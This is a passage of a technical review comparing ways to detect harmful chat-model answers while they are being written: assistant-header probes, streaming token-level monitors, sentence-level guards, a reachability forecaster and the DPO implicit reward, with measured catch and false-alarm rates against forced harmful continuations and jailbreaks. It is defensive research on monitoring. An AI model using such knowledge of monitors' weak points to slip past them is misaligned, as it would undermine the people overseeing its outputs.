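In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) used a probe on the answer itself. A short sequence of special tokens, the assistant header, precedes every reply a chat model writes, and safety training teaches the model to begin refusals right after this header. In a temporary copy of the conversation, the researchers inserted the header again in the middle of an answer and examined the model's activations there.

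The probe was trained on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations, with a reading every 25 tokens. Its accuracy on held-out conversations was above 99.5% across several model families, and a probe at the last written token was consistently worse. The header signal also became clearer as the answer lengthened, probably because the longer text contained more evidence of what the model was writing.

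The log-ratio, by contrast, becomes less informative after the opening of an answer. Inserting the header creates a new opening wherever the operator wants to check.

To test this, the researchers forced models to continue from long harmful answers written by a model they had deliberately misaligned. The table shows how often each method stopped Gemma 2 9B after 500 tokens of such text. The last column shows how often each method wrongly stopped answers to harmless XSTest questions.

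| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT | False alarms, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion parameters | 94.6% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8 billion parameters | 99.6% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 98.7% | 8.6% |
| Header, then wait for a refusal | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% | 6.2% |
| Header with probe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 0.4% |

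Without any of these methods, the model refused to continue in at most 1.3% of cases. The probe also reduced the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak on this model from above 50% to 2%. Each check took about 25 milliseconds regardless of the answer's length, whereas a guard took nearly 500 milliseconds for a 10,000-token response.

The probe still worked after further training weakened the model's refusals. After 1,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, it stopped more than 99% of forced harmful answers of 100 tokens. When the fine-tuning data were harmful, it stopped about 90% on Gemma 2.

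These detection rates may overstate how well the probe works, because the forced answers were long and plainly harmful. Its false alarm rate on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning was usually below 0.5% but reached 1.8% on one. That is low for published research but well above the rate a large service could tolerate.

The method in the table's third row is the most relevant to the implicit reward. The model writes up to 20 tokens after the inserted header, and the system stops the answer if those tokens contain a refusal. This method needs no labels, probe or reference model. An operator could combine it with the implicit reward by inserting the header midway through an answer and computing the log-ratio of a stock refusal at that point, but nobody appears to have tried this.

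### Monitors trained on unfinished answers

Guards trained on complete responses do badly when run on every partial response. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 classifier on complete responses, and it flagged 37% of harmless responses when applied after every token. Their Streaming Content Monitor, a model of the same size trained for partial text, flagged 2.3% of harmless responses and caught 97.2% of harmful ones. Given complete responses, Llama Guard 3 also flagged 2.3% of harmless ones but caught only 82.7% of harmful ones. The Streaming Content Monitor had the advantage of being trained on the dataset that supplied the test responses.

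For training, Li and colleagues needed to know which words in a response were harmful. They first looked for tokens whose likelihood differed greatly between an aligned model and an uncensored version of it, which is very close to using a log-ratio to find harm. After checking the results by hand, they concluded the method did not give reasonable labels.

This is some of the most direct evidence against a token-level alarm based on the log-ratio. It fits the earlier finding that punctuation and common words are among the largest outliers. But Li and colleagues tried to label individual words, which requires more precision than flagging a whole response. Uncensored models also differ from the reference models used in DPO.

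To create token labels for training the monitor, a language model first labels each sentence as harmful or harmless. In harmful sentences, nouns, verbs and other content words count as harmful, while words such as "of" do not. During training, a second component classifies the complete response, and an extra loss penalises the monitor if it classifies a response as harmful but none of its tokens as harmful. In use, the monitor stops the answer once it has flagged a number of tokens set by the operator. It stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%.

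The monitor's token scores can also improve DPO. Li and colleagues used them to weight each token's log-ratio in the rejected responses, so that training mainly lowered the probability of harmful words. GPT-4.1 gave the resulting model an average harmlessness rating of 5.9 out of 10 across five categories, compared with 4.9 after ordinary DPO. But the harmlessness rating in the physical harm category fell from 5.7 to 3.9. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the weighted model's implicit reward was better at detecting harm.

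ResponseGuard can also monitor an answer as the model writes it, by checking the text so far after each sentence. Na found that it stopped 95% of harmful answers before they finished, typically after 7% of the text, but also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. False alarms can therefore accumulate over repeated checks even when the score is well calibrated for complete responses.

Another approach is to predict how bad an answer will become. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, trained a small network on a language model's activations to do this. An existing classifier of offensive tweets first gives each partial answer a safety score, 0.5 minus the probability that the text is offensive. The network, called BRT-Align, then learns to predict the lowest safety score that the answer will reach:

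V(text so far) = the smaller of the current safety score and V(text after the next token)

If the scores will be 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, the correct prediction at the first token is the lowest of these, −0.2, and an alarm set at zero goes off immediately. A simpler version predicts only the final score, 0.1, and doesn't set off the alarm. The implicit reward's running total is also a forecast, but it tends to react late.

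On Llama 2 7B, BRT-Align caught 98.5% of offensive answers and wrongly flagged 25% of inoffensive ones, while the simpler version caught 96.0% and wrongly flagged 16%. Across five models, BRT-Align's first correct alarm came after 7 to 12 tokens on average, compared with 10 to 29 for the simpler version.

These results are weaker than they seem because the tweet classifier supplied both the training and test labels. BRT-Align may therefore have learned to predict the classifier's mistakes too. For example, the classifier would probably label a polite recipe for poison as safe. The method also assumes that the model always chooses its most probable next token, which many deployed systems don't do.

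### Choosing between the monitors

The table compares the implicit reward with other ways to detect harmful answers. "Untested" means there appears to be no published measurement.

| | Implicit reward | Explicit reward model | Guard classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for training | None beyond the preference pairs used for tuning | Preference pairs | Texts marked safe or unsafe, often tens of thousands or more | Texts marked safe or unsafe, 30,000 to 70,000 in the studies above |
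| Added computation | A pass through a reference model, usually as large as the policy | A pass through a separate model, which can be smaller | A pass through a separate model, from 0.3 billion parameters | About 0.1% to 3% of the policy's computation for prompts |
| Comparable across prompts | No, because the prompt constant is missing | Partly, because training doesn't fix the level for each prompt | Yes, because training uses absolute labels | Yes, for the same reason |
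| Use on unfinished answers | Possible to compute; untested for harm | Untested for harm | Works well after training on partial text | Works well at the assistant header |
| Harm detection with a fixed threshold | Untested | Untested | 97.2% caught with 2.3% false alarms, for the Streaming Content Monitor | At least 99.7% of forced harmful answers caught, with 0.4% false alarms on XSTest |

The last row mixes different tests, so it doesn't show that probes are better than guards. An operator who can get labels and access the model's activations should still probably start with a probe. A probe needs much less compute than the implicit reward, and researchers have measured how well probes detect harm.

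The implicit reward saves less labelling than it appears to. If an operator can describe the harm in writing, a language model can generate labelled examples, as it did for the Anthropic probes. Every monitor also needs some labelled traffic to set its threshold and check its false positive rate. An operator with no labels could instead insert the assistant header and check whether the model refuses.

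The implicit reward is most useful where people can recognise a worse answer but haven't written down what makes it worse. A company might have thousands of comparisons by specialists in benefits law, for example, but no definition of a harmful answer from which to generate examples. The tuned model's log-ratio already contains some of the specialists' judgement. An explicit reward model trained on the same comparisons would be a natural alternative, but it would require another training run.

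The log-ratio could also help choose which answers people should label first. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 2,000 would contain about two harmful answers. If harmful answers were ten times as common among those with the lowest log-ratios, labelling 2,000 of those instead would find about 20. A false alarm at this stage would waste a reviewer's time but wouldn't interrupt a user. The operator should still label some answers at random, because harmful answers that the model gives readily won't have low log-ratios.
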